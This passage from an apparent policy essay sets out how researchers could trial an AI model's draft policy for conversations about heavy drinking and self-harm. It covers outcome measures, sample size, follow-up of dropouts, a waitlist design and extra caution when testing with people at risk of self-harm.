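Even a model that follows the draft perfectly might not help anyone, so researchers also need to measure what happens to users. For Ruth, the main outcome is how many evenings a month she drinks heavily, and for Sam, it is how often he hurts himself. Researchers should also track how many users leave, what happens to them afterwards, and how many users attend a group or appointment rather than just click on a link. *Position* recommends collecting such information only from people who opt in, and no more than necessary. A short monthly questionnaire would be enough for most of this.

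The easiest trial to justify would recruit adults who already use an assistant to avoid drinking. Half would get the company's current version and half a version trained on the draft policy. Nobody would lose access, both versions would respond to emergencies, and an independent committee could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. If the number of heavy-drinking evenings a month has a standard deviation of 5 across participants, researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one evening a month.

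Researchers would have to follow up everyone, including people who stop using the assistant. Otherwise, a version that annoyed the heaviest drinkers so much that they stopped using it would appear to have reduced drinking.

This trial would compare two policies, but it wouldn't show whether having an assistant is better than having none. To test that, researchers could recruit people who want to drink less and don't yet use a chatbot for it, then offer half of them an assistant now and the other half the same assistant in two months. Both groups could use any other help in the meantime. The difference in how much the groups drink during those two months would give the first good estimate of how much drinking an assistant displaces.

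Testing the policy for self-harm needs more caution. The first trial should probably recruit people already in specialist care, as the BlueIce trial did, so that a clinician can step in if someone gets worse. Sam would not qualify, because he has told nobody. A company would have to rely on evidence from people with more support when deciding how its assistant should respond to him, so it should be less confident that the policy works for him.

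If people given the draft version drank less, or drank the same and were less likely to leave, companies would have good reason to adopt it. If they were less likely to seek treatment and drank more, the draft would be too accepting, and the assistant should mention other sources of help sooner and more often.
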